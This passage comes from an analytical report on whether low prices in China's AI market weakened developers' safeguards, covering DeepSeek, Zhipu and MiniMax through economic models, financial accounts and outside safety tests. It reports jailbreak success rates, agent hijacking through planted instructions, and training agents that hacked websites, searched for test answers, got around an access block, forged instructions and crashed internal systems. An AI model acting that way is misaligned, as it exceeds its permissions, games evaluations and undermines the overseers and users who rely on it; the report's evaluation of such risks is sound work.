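where G is the yearly gross profit, S is the yearly cost of the programme, r is the rate at which the company discounts future money, and d is the yearly chance of discovery. With r at 20 percent, the developer at the low price should keep the programme only if the chance of discovery is at least 24 percent a year. At the high price, a chance of 0.4 percent is enough.

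The theory only partly fits the Chinese market. Outsiders can discover weak refusals quite easily, especially when a model's weights are open, but they may never learn that a company skipped a biological test. The larger problem is that Klein and Leffler assume that bad quality hurts the buyer. A shop that uses a model to answer customers loses nothing when a stranger gets weapons instructions from the same model, so it may keep using the model even after it finds out. In that case, a high price wouldn't protect safety either.

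Future profit can also come from businesses other than selling tokens. A loss-making start-up may be protecting the profits it hopes to earn later. A large group may fear that a scandal would damage its cloud or payments business, which could give it good reason to maintain safeguards on a model that it gives away.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies have a reason to build safe AI if customers want safety and can recognise it, and that liability law and regulation can also provide one. Where these are weak, companies that gain from being first may invest less in safety than they would if they could trust their rivals to be equally careful. Foreign customers might supply some of the missing demand for safety, since Graylin and colleagues describe them as Chinese developers' main source of growth. According to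 Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, one Chinese source hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt Chinese models. Such buyers could ask for test results, although the source didn't say that any had.

### A race without prices

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model, without prices, of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

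Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the cost balance at

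s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

In this theory, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their rivals. If two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the same example is 67 percent, because the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. This fits the Chinese market, where public rankings show developers where their rivals stand. One researcher told Lingua Sinica's writer that the company judged new models through Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis. The models are also often close in quality, so a leader can't slow down much without losing its lead.

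Other assumptions fit the Chinese market poorly. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, whereas Chinese developers release models every few months and several can sell at the same time. A company that loses one round can try again, which should make it less desperate to win. But each team in the race would bear the full harm of a disaster it caused, while a real developer may bear little of the harm when criminals misuse its model. Armstrong and colleagues may therefore overstate both the pressure to win and the fear of disaster that restrains it.

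Enmity, which in the theory means how much a team loses when a rival wins, is also hard to estimate. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes laboratories that respect one another and all fear ByteDance. A reader who claimed to work at one of them replied that the rivalry was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Both accounts describe how researchers feel about their rivals, but a laboratory can lose just as many customers to a rival it respects.

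### What visitors heard in Chinese laboratories

The Interconnects and Lingua Sinica accounts come from the same nine-day trip around the start of May 2026, when a group of American and British writers and researchers visited companies including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Alibaba Cloud. Lingua Sinica's writer became convinced that competition was pushing companies to release agents as quickly as possible while their technicians were still struggling to control the agents. A developer who trained one company's agents said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and had also drawn on METR's work.

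This developer's team knew about the problem and about foreign methods for dealing with it, which counts against the simplest know-how explanation, that the team was unaware of them. The team may still not have known how to solve the problem, and American companies have also struggled to keep their agents within bounds.

Lingua Sinica describes a "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every laboratory visited on the trip, including those with plenty of computing power. If this is accurate, a lack of resources can't fully explain the habit. However, the phrase is the writer's own, and technicians at some of these companies had been working on agent safety for months before the regulator issued guidance. The writer also blames commercial haste for an incident in which an agent in Tencent's WeChat tried to get past China's internet controls during a test. This is a guess, and a carefully tested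 agent might have done the same.

A shortage of chips is a competing explanation for small testing budgets. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. Developers told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, though they were also arguing for looser American export controls.

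Several visitors found that researchers regarded safety as someone else's job. The researchers described in Interconnected agreed that AI should not do bad things but expected the government to prevent it. Graylin and colleagues likewise found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. But Lingua Sinica's writer was told, in one late-night conversation, that the internet regulator was mostly leaving the industry alone so that it could develop. If these accounts are right, companies are waiting for safety instructions that the regulator is in no hurry to issue.

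The Cognitive Revolution's host, who made a separate trip in July, thought that large technology companies were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups racing to catch up. He suggested that the large companies might have more to lose, more money to spend or more mature habits, but couldn't say which mattered most. At one of them, senior managers, including the head of AI security, insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks. He thought some start-ups were reassured by following the Americans, reasoning that if a model of similar ability had been available for a year without a disaster, another one would probably do little harm. That reasoning gives a company a motive to skip tests regardless of its prices. It also fails if the earlier model had a filter and the new one is released with open weights.

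### How far to trust the testimony

The hosts had reasons to make a good impression. Lingua Sinica's writer acknowledges that The Beijing News quoted one of them calling the visit a chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Admissions that hurt a company's image, such as the trouble with agents that hack websites, are therefore more believable than its assurances that it takes safety seriously.

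Silence about risk is harder to interpret. Interconnects reported that questions about the wider effects of AI met with "simple confusion". It first attributed this partly to humility, but a later correction gave more weight to an education and a political system that discourage such debates. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang, the only member of the group who had grown up in China, describes researchers at different companies giving the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. She took this as a safe thing to say to Westerners who might write it down. An unnamed researcher in Shenzhen, speaking in a café, told jasmi.news in 2025, "We don't think about risks at all", though he may have been joking.

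The accounts of the spring trip also aren't fully independent, because the writers attended many of the same meetings and read one another's work. Most of the people they met were core researchers, many of them doctoral students on long internships. These researchers can describe the pressure to finish a model but may never have seen a safety budget. The people they met spoke about competition and speed, but the writers don't report any of them blaming low prices for a skipped test.

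## DeepSeek, which set off the price war

DeepSeek charges little for its models, and they have done badly in safety tests since early 2025. The price-war explanation predicts this combination, but other facts about DeepSeek are harder to reconcile with it. The company set its own prices, said they covered its costs, and went almost three years without outside investors. It also measured one of its main weaknesses and published the result.

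### Who paid for the models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who had worked on automated trading with machine learning since graduate school. By the end of 2017 nearly all of High-Flyer's strategies relied on AI models, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*. Liang set up DeepSeek in July 2023, and High-Flyer funded it.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, he explained why DeepSeek-V2 was priced at 1 yuan per million input tokens. His rule, as 鉅亨網 summarises it, was to keep a thin margin above cost, without subsidising customers or taking an excessive profit. He also told Waves that money had never been the company's problem, but the American embargo on advanced chips was. If that was true, thin margins can't have stopped DeepSeek from hiring safety testers.

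DeepSeek later published figures that make its margin look large. On 1 March 2025 it reported that renting chips for one day of its service cost about $87,000. It would have taken in about $562,000 that day if it had billed every token at the price of its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek called this a profit of 545 percent, measured against cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of about 85 percent.

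DeepSeek said its real income was much lower than the theoretical figure, because many customers used V3, which cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. It didn't publish the real figure. By its numbers, 15.5 percent of the theoretical income would have covered the cost of the chips. If it collected half, it had about $71 million a year left for research and staff. Testing on the American scale, roughly estimated at $25 million a year, would have taken 35 percent of that. This would have been a heavy expense if DeepSeek had depended on token sales alone, but it had other sources of money.

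Two days after launching V4-Pro in 2026, DeepSeek cut its input price from 12 yuan to 3. This is hard to reconcile with Liang's rule of keeping only a thin margin over cost, because either 12 yuan left a large margin or 3 yuan was far below cost.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*. Most investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. He had told them beforehand that basic research came before short-term profit. These terms remove most of the pressure investors can put on a start-up to grow quickly. The one exception was China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. The Chinese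 state is therefore the only new investor that could vote for better safeguards.

By October DeepSeek was completing a second funding round of about 100 billion yuan, twice its original target, with the battery maker CATL and Tencent among the largest investors. The estimated $25 million for a year of testing is less than 0.2 percent of that sum. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the company has begun spending more on data centres. It has also hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. Both accounts of the round rely on unnamed sources, one of whom warned the terms could still change.

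A listed company has to please shareholders, which may push DeepSeek towards faster releases. But this pressure comes too late to explain its record. Reports of a first funding round were circulating when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so wanting to impress investors may have affected that model, but it is very unlikely to have affected R1, which came out fifteen months earlier.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

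DeepSeek published a full account of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, including how it had trained the model to be safe. It collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each answer labelled safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines. It used these to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers for safety. DeepSeek then trained R1 on general questions, reinforcing answers that scored well. The reward model scored R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

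This method is well known, but DeepSeek used the general questions and their scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. It says it kept this training short because a model trained for longer against such scores learned to get higher scores while getting worse at programming problems. The paper's example concerns the scorer for helpfulness, so it doesn't show that longer safety training would have done the same damage. It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek was limited by what it knew how to do and how much it was making a choice. A better scorer would have allowed longer training, but with the one it had, DeepSeek chose to protect R1's programming ability.

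The company also filters its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes its statement that automatic filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringements from the raw data. The report, which grades DeepSeek on what it discloses, gives it credit for naming the method but none for explaining how it works. The list doesn't mention instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers, although DeepSeek could at least try to filter for those, since it can filter for spam.

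The jailbreak rate DeepSeek reported for R1, up to three times those of its rivals, comes from a safety report in a supplement to the Nature paper. Lingua Sinica pointed out that the rivals were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, which has its headquarters in the same city as DeepSeek. To make this comparison, DeepSeek's staff had to collect jailbreaks, run them against the rival models and score the answers. So by September 2025 at the latest, the company knew how to measure the problem and knew that others had done better.

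The supplement gives results with and without the filter on DeepSeek's hosted service, which the company relied on to make up for the model's weakness. As with any open model, the filter doesn't cover people who download R1 or use it through another host, and they include many of the people DeepSeek wants to reach. Liang has strong reasons to keep publishing weights. According to 鉅亨網, he thinks secrecy gives a company only a short-lived advantage, and that its lasting value lies in its team and culture.

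The price war also poorly explains why DeepSeek chose a filter over extra training. A company with thin margins should prefer extra training, which it pays for once, to a filter, whose cost grows with sales. DeepSeek may have needed a filter anyway to satisfy Chinese rules on political content, in which case screening for other harmful material would have cost little more.

This doesn't completely rule out the know-how explanation, because measuring a weakness is easier than fixing it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, although DeepSeek had built both on the same base. Teaching a model to reason may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and DeepSeek, which was among the first to publish a reasoning model, may not have known how to prevent that. *Thoughtology* also says that R1 had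 not undergone extensive safety training, but the study appeared five months before the Nature paper, so it couldn't take the 106,000 prompts into account.

DeepSeek's frugality may have mattered more than any lack of money. The company put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000 in chip rental, excluding staff and the base model itself. A $25 million testing programme would have cost 85 times as much. DeepSeek could probably have raised the money from Liang's fund, but managers used to such small sums might still have thought the programme extravagant.

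### How the models did under test

Three outside groups have published figures on how often jailbreaks work on DeepSeek's models. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 within two weeks of its release (Fortune, 2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

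| Testers | Model as tested | Harmful requests answered | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania, January 2025 | R1 | All 50, with jailbreaks | Other leading models resisted some |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528, downloaded weights | 94 percent, with a common jailbreak | 8 percent for American models |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4-Pro, through DeepSeek's API | None when asked directly, 98 to 100 percent with jailbreaks | None |

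The percentages can't show whether DeepSeek improved, because each group used its own requests and jailbreaks. But the groups' agreement is hard to dismiss, since all three used different methods over sixteen months and found almost no resistance to jailbreaks.

CAISI's evaluation is the most thorough of the three. It compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Besides jailbreaks, it tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords.

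Hijacking harms paying customers as well as outsiders, which gives developers a commercial incentive to prevent it. DeepSeek also did badly on this test, so indifference to harm to outsiders can't fully explain its weak safeguards. Perhaps few customers were running agents on its models in 2025, or few knew about the risk.

By CAISI's measures, R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, and V3.1, released in August, was more capable but less secure. Inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain this, because DeepSeek's safeguards should then have improved with each release.

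There are two reasons to question the fairness of the comparison. CAISI ran weights that it had downloaded, as Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the test did not include DeepSeek's filter. The result is a good guide for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a poorer one for people who use DeepSeek's app. The evaluators also work for a government that competes with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates", and in October 2026 the government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek.

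CAISI has, however, also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it found that one American model did the same work as V3.1 for 35 percent less on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. But in the spring of 2026 it found that V4-Pro was cheaper than the nearest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI probably would not have reported the 2026 result if it had set out only to discredit DeepSeek.

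A Chinese team reached a similar conclusion about safety. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, which have no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. It tested reasoning models four times on each problem, using newly written or newly collected problems that developers were unlikely to have trained on. In the safety part, another model judged whether an answer contained enough detail to help with something harmful. When the final answer was safe, it also checked the reasoning for such detail, since a user who can read the reasoning can get the information there.

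The team concluded that open-weight reasoning models "may tend to show more vulnerability" to harmful prompts and jailbreaks. The caution is justified because the tests were fairly small and many of the error bars were wide. For DeepSeek, the team also had to combine results from the official service and outside hosts, which may filter differently. The finding is about open-weight models as a group, so DeepSeek's weakness may come partly from being open-weight, as some other companies' models are.

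### Whether V4 was better

V4-Pro gave DeepSeek a chance to fix the weaknesses found in earlier tests. The model refused every harmful request that Struppek and colleagues made directly, so DeepSeek can evidently train a model to recognise such requests. But the refusals failed almost completely under jailbreaks. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so whatever filter the company ran there didn't make up for those failures. This is a serious problem because DeepSeek had offered its hosted filter as the remedy.

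One of the weaknesses had been public since V3.2, the previous model, and DeepSeek hadn't fixed it. The company could have trained V4 against the published example. Other jailbreaks would have remained, and fixing them one at a time doesn't make a model robust. But a company that leaves a published weakness unfixed for months is giving the work low priority, however skilled it is. Lack of time is a poor excuse too, since more than a year passed between R1 and V4.

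CAISI evaluated V4-Pro's ability and cost but not its safeguards. It placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about two months behind. By either estimate, the argument that Chinese models are too weak to need dangerous-capability tests applies less to V4 than to any earlier DeepSeek model.

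DeepSeek V4's safeguards were apparently weaker than those a domestic rival, Z.ai, built at about the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for comparison. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, though much more often than the American ones, and appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks. CAISI tested the American models with their filters and the Chinese ones without any, which widens the gap between the countries but doesn't affect the comparison among the Chinese models.

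DeepSeek has been more thorough about political content. Writing about another Chinese model in late 2025, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The same model answered 94 percent of malicious requests under a jailbreak. The two results are not directly comparable, because a model may refuse a plain political question and still answer a jailbreak prompt about the same subject. But they suggest that DeepSeek can train restrictions into a model's weights when it has a strong reason to.

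### Candour about misbehaving agents

In its 2026 technical papers, DeepSeek has written more openly than other Chinese developers about agents that misbehave during training. Colville compared what the companies admit and found that several had seen agents search the internet for answers to their test tasks. DeepSeek also reported that its model got around a block on its access, tried to forge official instructions and brought down some of the company's internal systems. None of the companies reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or damaging anyone else's systems.

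No Chinese rule required DeepSeek to publish this, and the details are unflattering. Volunteering such failures suggests that the company knows the risks and isn't anxious to hide them. The F that the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek doesn't reflect anything the company published after early June 2026.

DeepSeek has been most open about the kind of safety problem that also gets in the way of its research. An agent that cheats on its tasks earns a reward without learning the skill, which makes the model worse, and one that crashes the servers interrupts the training run. DeepSeek would have to deal with both problems even if it cared only about the model's ability. A user who gets help with a biological weapon causes no such trouble for the training team. DeepSeek's openness about the first kind of problem is therefore little evidence of how it handles the rest.

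### A small staff with other interests

A defender of DeepSeek could attribute this record mostly to staffing rather than prices. The company has a small staff, which Liang hired to do basic research, so every person who tests for misuse is one fewer working on the next model. More money wouldn't solve this quickly, because experienced testers of biological and cyber risks are scarce and a new group takes time to become useful. This explanation fits the record better than the price war does, because it accounts for why DeepSeek publishes its failures in detail, attends to the ones that interest its researchers, and leaves a known jailbreak open.

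But DeepSeek also chose the size of its staff. Liang's own 20 billion yuan would pay for the $25 million-a-year programme for about a century, and DeepSeek could have hired an outside organisation to test its models. A lack of specialists is a much better excuse for not running a biology test in 2024 than in 2026. A focus on research doesn't rule out safety work either, since some of the hardest research problems concern safety. Staff size and research focus are therefore part of the incentive explanation, which is that DeepSeek could have done more but had no incentive to.

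The money raised in 2026 will make this easier to judge. If a small staff was the main obstacle, DeepSeek's safeguards should improve as it hires. If they don't improve while the company builds more data centres, its priorities are the better explanation.

Low prices may still have weakened safeguards at other companies. DeepSeek could charge little because a hedge fund paid for its research, but its competitors had to match its prices without a hedge fund's backing. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, the share prices of two competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell, according to The Straits Times.

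## Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups with published accounts

Zhipu and MiniMax were among the competitors that had to match DeepSeek's prices, so the price-war explanation should fit them better than it fits DeepSeek. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their published accounts show what they earned from selling tokens, what they spent on research and who covered the difference.

### Zhipu's income and its margin on tokens

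Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was founded in 2019. For years it earned most of its money by installing models on large organisations' own computers ("on-premise deployment"). Its revenue has more than doubled every year since 2022, but until 2024 its research spending grew faster.

| Zhipu, million yuan | Revenue | Research spending | Research spending per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
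| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | 2,131.2 | 2.2 |

Zhipu's figures up to 2024 come from its prospectus, as summarised in GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025). The later ones come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its previous name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued as Z.AI. Zhipu's net loss grew from about 140 million yuan in 2022 to 2.96 billion in 2024, according to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*, and reached 4.72 billion in 2025. Research spending quadrupled in 2024, the year the price war began, so low token prices did not stop Zhipu from spending heavily on what it considered important.

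The API business earned very little. The two results announcements give its margin only from 2024 onwards, so they show the recovery but not whether the margin fell when the price war began.

| Zhipu's API business, million yuan | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 48.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 percent |
| First half of 2025 | 29.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 percent |
| Second half of 2025 | 161.3 | 36.1 | 22 percent |
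| First half of 2026 | 825.2 | 202.9 | 24.6 percent |

(The second half of 2025 is the full year minus the first half.)

Zhipu's API margin of 3.3 percent is as thin as the price-war explanation assumes. But in 2024 the API brought in less than a sixth of the company's revenue, and on-premise work had a margin of 66 percent. If Zhipu had sold the same number of tokens that year at prices high enough for a 60 percent margin, its gross profit would have been about 69 million yuan higher. That would have covered the hypothetical safety programme used earlier, at 40 million yuan a year, but so would moving 2 percent of the research budget to safety.

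This calculation may understate the damage, because low token prices can also weaken a company's position when it sells on-premise installations. Zhipu's margin on these installations fell to 48.8 percent in 2025 and to 37.9 percent in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the decline to higher delivery costs and a change in what it sells, and does not mention pressure on prices.

Price rises in 2026 contributed less to the recovery of Zhipu's API margin than the company's account suggests. The margin had already reached 22 percent in the second half of 2025. Zhipu then reported that its average API price had risen by about 101 percent since the start of 2026 and that the cost of producing a token had fallen by 80 percent. Together, these changes would lift a 22 percent margin above 90 percent, but the margin for the half-year was 24.6 percent. Subscriptions may explain much of the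 gap, since Zhipu counts them in the same business but prices them separately. Most of the fall in costs may also have come late in the period. Gross profit from the API still rose more than fivefold in half a year, mainly because Zhipu sold much more.

### MiniMax's accounts

MiniMax sells access to its models and runs consumer products, including the video generator Hailuo AI. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of $116.6 million, gross profit of $20.8 million and research spending of $296.9 million. The gross margin was 17.9 percent, and research spending was about 14 times gross profit.

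The company presents this margin as an improvement on 12.1 percent a year earlier. But BriefGlance's *MiniMax* (2026) puts its margin for all of 2025 at 25.4 percent, so it must have been about a third in the second half of that year. Sales then grew to 2.4 times their level in that half, while gross profit grew by only about a quarter.

Price competition could have caused that fall, but the timing of MiniMax's price changes doesn't match it well. Caixin Global (2026) reported at the start of June that MiniMax had recently raised its API prices because demand was strong and computing was scarce. MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 model around mid-June, when the half-year was nearly over. Higher server costs could also have reduced the margin, as could subscribers who used more tokens than their fees covered.

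### Investors paid for the research

Zhipu spent 12.5 times its gross profit on research in 2024, 10.7 times in 2025 and 8.5 times in the first half of 2026. Even if serving customers had cost nothing in that half-year, revenue would have covered only 45 percent of Zhipu's research spending and 39 percent of MiniMax's. Both companies would still have depended on investors if they had charged somewhat more per token.

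MiniMax confirms that it met its cash needs mainly through financing. At the end of June it held $1.32 billion, enough for more than two years of losses at the current rate. Zhipu's 4 billion yuan in cash would last about a year, and its bank loans had more than tripled in six months to 2.2 billion yuan. Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan through a listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global.

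Both companies could have afforded serious testing with their investors' money. A programme on the American scale, roughly estimated at $25 million a year, would have taken about 4 percent of either company's research spending. Staff are a small part of the cost of developing these models. Zhipu's average employee costs about 1 million yuan a year, so the hypothetical programme of 40 million yuan would pay for about 40 people at a company of 981. It would take less than 1 percent of the research budget.

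The accounts give more support to the claim that companies hurry. Zhipu tells shareholders that leading a ranking at one moment now matters less than continuing to bring out better models "at a faster pace and with better cost-efficiency". It released six versions of its main model, GLM, in about eleven months. A company that measures itself this way, and needs new investors within a year, has a reason to resist anything that slows a release. But Zhipu spends so much on research that it would probably have needed those investors even without a price war.

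### What the accounts say about safety

Zhipu's review of the first half of 2026 gives its total staff and payroll but no figures for safety staff or safety spending. MiniMax reports 568 employees and their pay, also without separate figures for safety, and its business review, outlook and financial discussion do not mention AI safety. Companies rarely divide research spending by subject in their accounts, so the missing figures don't prove that nobody at either company works on safety.

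Zhipu's plans for its listing money are similar. It intended to spend 70 percent on research and development, according to China Daily (2026). Jiemian reports that about 10 percent would go towards improving its model platform and the rest towards partnerships and general purposes. The research share could fund safety work, but Zhipu set no separate sum aside for it.

Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) lists twelve principal risks for 2025, including dependence on suppliers of computing power, competition, the loss of senior staff and stricter regulation. It does not list the risk that someone might use a model to cause serious harm, or that an agent might get out of control. The list is a summary that refers readers to the prospectus. According to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*, the prospectus warns about the burden of complying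 with Chinese rules on content, data security and military use. Because the danger to shareholders in these warnings comes from the regulator, they fit the explanation based on the law better than the one based on prices.

Zhipu's review of 2025 had no section on safety, but its interim results, published by the end of August 2026, have several pages on it. They cover tests by security teams, restricted access to the most sensitive capabilities and the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Zhipu argues that safety is not merely a cost, because confirmation by outsiders helps business customers decide whether to use a model. Nearly all of this material concerns hacking. Zhipu describes no tests for biological risks. It also describes none for loss of control, although it tells shareholders that it wants each GLM model to build the training environments for its successor.

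### The Seoul promise and the survey

In May 2024, the month it first cut its prices, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had not published a framework.

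Lack of money is a poor excuse for this, since a few specialists could write such a document in some months. The larger expense comes later, if the framework requires the company to delay a model, and a company in a race may want to avoid that commitment. The law also seems to matter. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI did so despite failing the index overall. The Chinese government had set no comparable deadline for Zhipu.

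Zhipu was also the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, nearly half of which was about the treatment of whistleblowers. Even so, the institute's recommendations say that Zhipu lacks a clear channel for whistleblowers and a clear structure for making safety decisions. The institute credits Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers, building some safety research into its products and having some procedures for handling incidents. Its harshest criticism is that Zhipu leaves the largest risks to government guidance, which it says amounts to "complete passivity". Like the Seoul signature, answering the survey shows that Zhipu wants outsiders to regard it as responsible, but neither step required much of the company.

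### GLM-5.2 under test

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave the model offensive hacking tasks and "dual-use" biology tasks, which could help either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. SaferAI also judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields.

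The American government's evaluation was more mixed. CAISI (2026) agreed that GLM-5.2 would help users develop cyberattacks, but found that it declined some sensitive questions about biology. The two results can both be right if the testers gave the model different kinds of work. A model may recognise an alarming question and still carry out a dangerous step as part of a longer task.

A refusal count of zero on hacking tasks should also be interpreted carefully. People who defend computer systems look for the same weaknesses as attackers, and Zhipu was developing a business in that field. A model that refused all offensive work would have been less useful to those customers. This is a commercial reason for weak safeguards, but it has nothing to do with low prices, and it doesn't explain why the model attempted every biology task.

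A lack of know-how probably isn't the whole problem. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than its Chinese rivals in CAISI's tests, so Zhipu had found more effective methods than they had. But because the weights were open, better refusal training would have protected people mainly against misuse through hosted services.

Zhipu could no longer argue convincingly that its models were too weak to need tests. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Some start-ups were reassured by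 a year of experience with similar American models, but for GLM-5.2 there were only a few months of such experience.

### Whether safeguards improved as prices rose

If thin margins caused Zhipu's weak safeguards, higher prices should have led to better ones. Zhipu raised its prices in three stages in 2026, according to its accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Prices | Releases and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
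| February | Coding subscription up 30 percent, discount for new customers withdrawn | |
| By March | API prices 83 percent above the end of 2025 | Review of 2025 without a safety section |
| June | | GLM-5.2 released, with weak safeguards against hacking |
| August | API prices about 101 percent above the start of the year | GLM-5.3 released, weights held back for two weeks |

Zhipu had made most of its price increase by March, when it announced that the market was moving away from "a blind price war". It released GLM-5.2 three months later, and SaferAI found that the model refused nothing. The average price rose by only another 10 percent between March and August, yet Zhipu took far more care over GLM-5.3 than over GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis's findings on GLM-5.3 are consistent with this.

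The model's skill at hacking had changed since June. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its controls. By Zhipu's own figures, its best model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark and came third behind them on another. This sequence fits the explanation that developers test a model once they believe it is dangerous, and gives little support to the price-war explanation.

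The price-war explanation could still hold if extra income takes months to turn into staff and tests, because GLM-5.3 may then have benefited from prices set in February. But Zhipu's headcount fell from 1,094 at the end of 2025 to 981 in June, although a safety team could have grown while other departments shrank. Zhipu also introduced a lower price in August with GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2 and, according to Zhipu, outperforms it.

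The two-week delay was a real precaution, but it cost Zhipu little money because the company held back only the weights and could keep selling access to the model. The delay presumably even helped its sales, since no other company could host GLM-5.3 in the meantime. The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary safeguard with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

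Zhipu also tells shareholders that it makes the most sensitive hacking capabilities available only to verified researchers. This restriction works only on its own service, not on downloaded weights. The company invited outside security teams to assess the high-risk capabilities before publication, and claims that outsiders judge the balance between release and risk. Its results don't name the teams, so this claim is hard to check.

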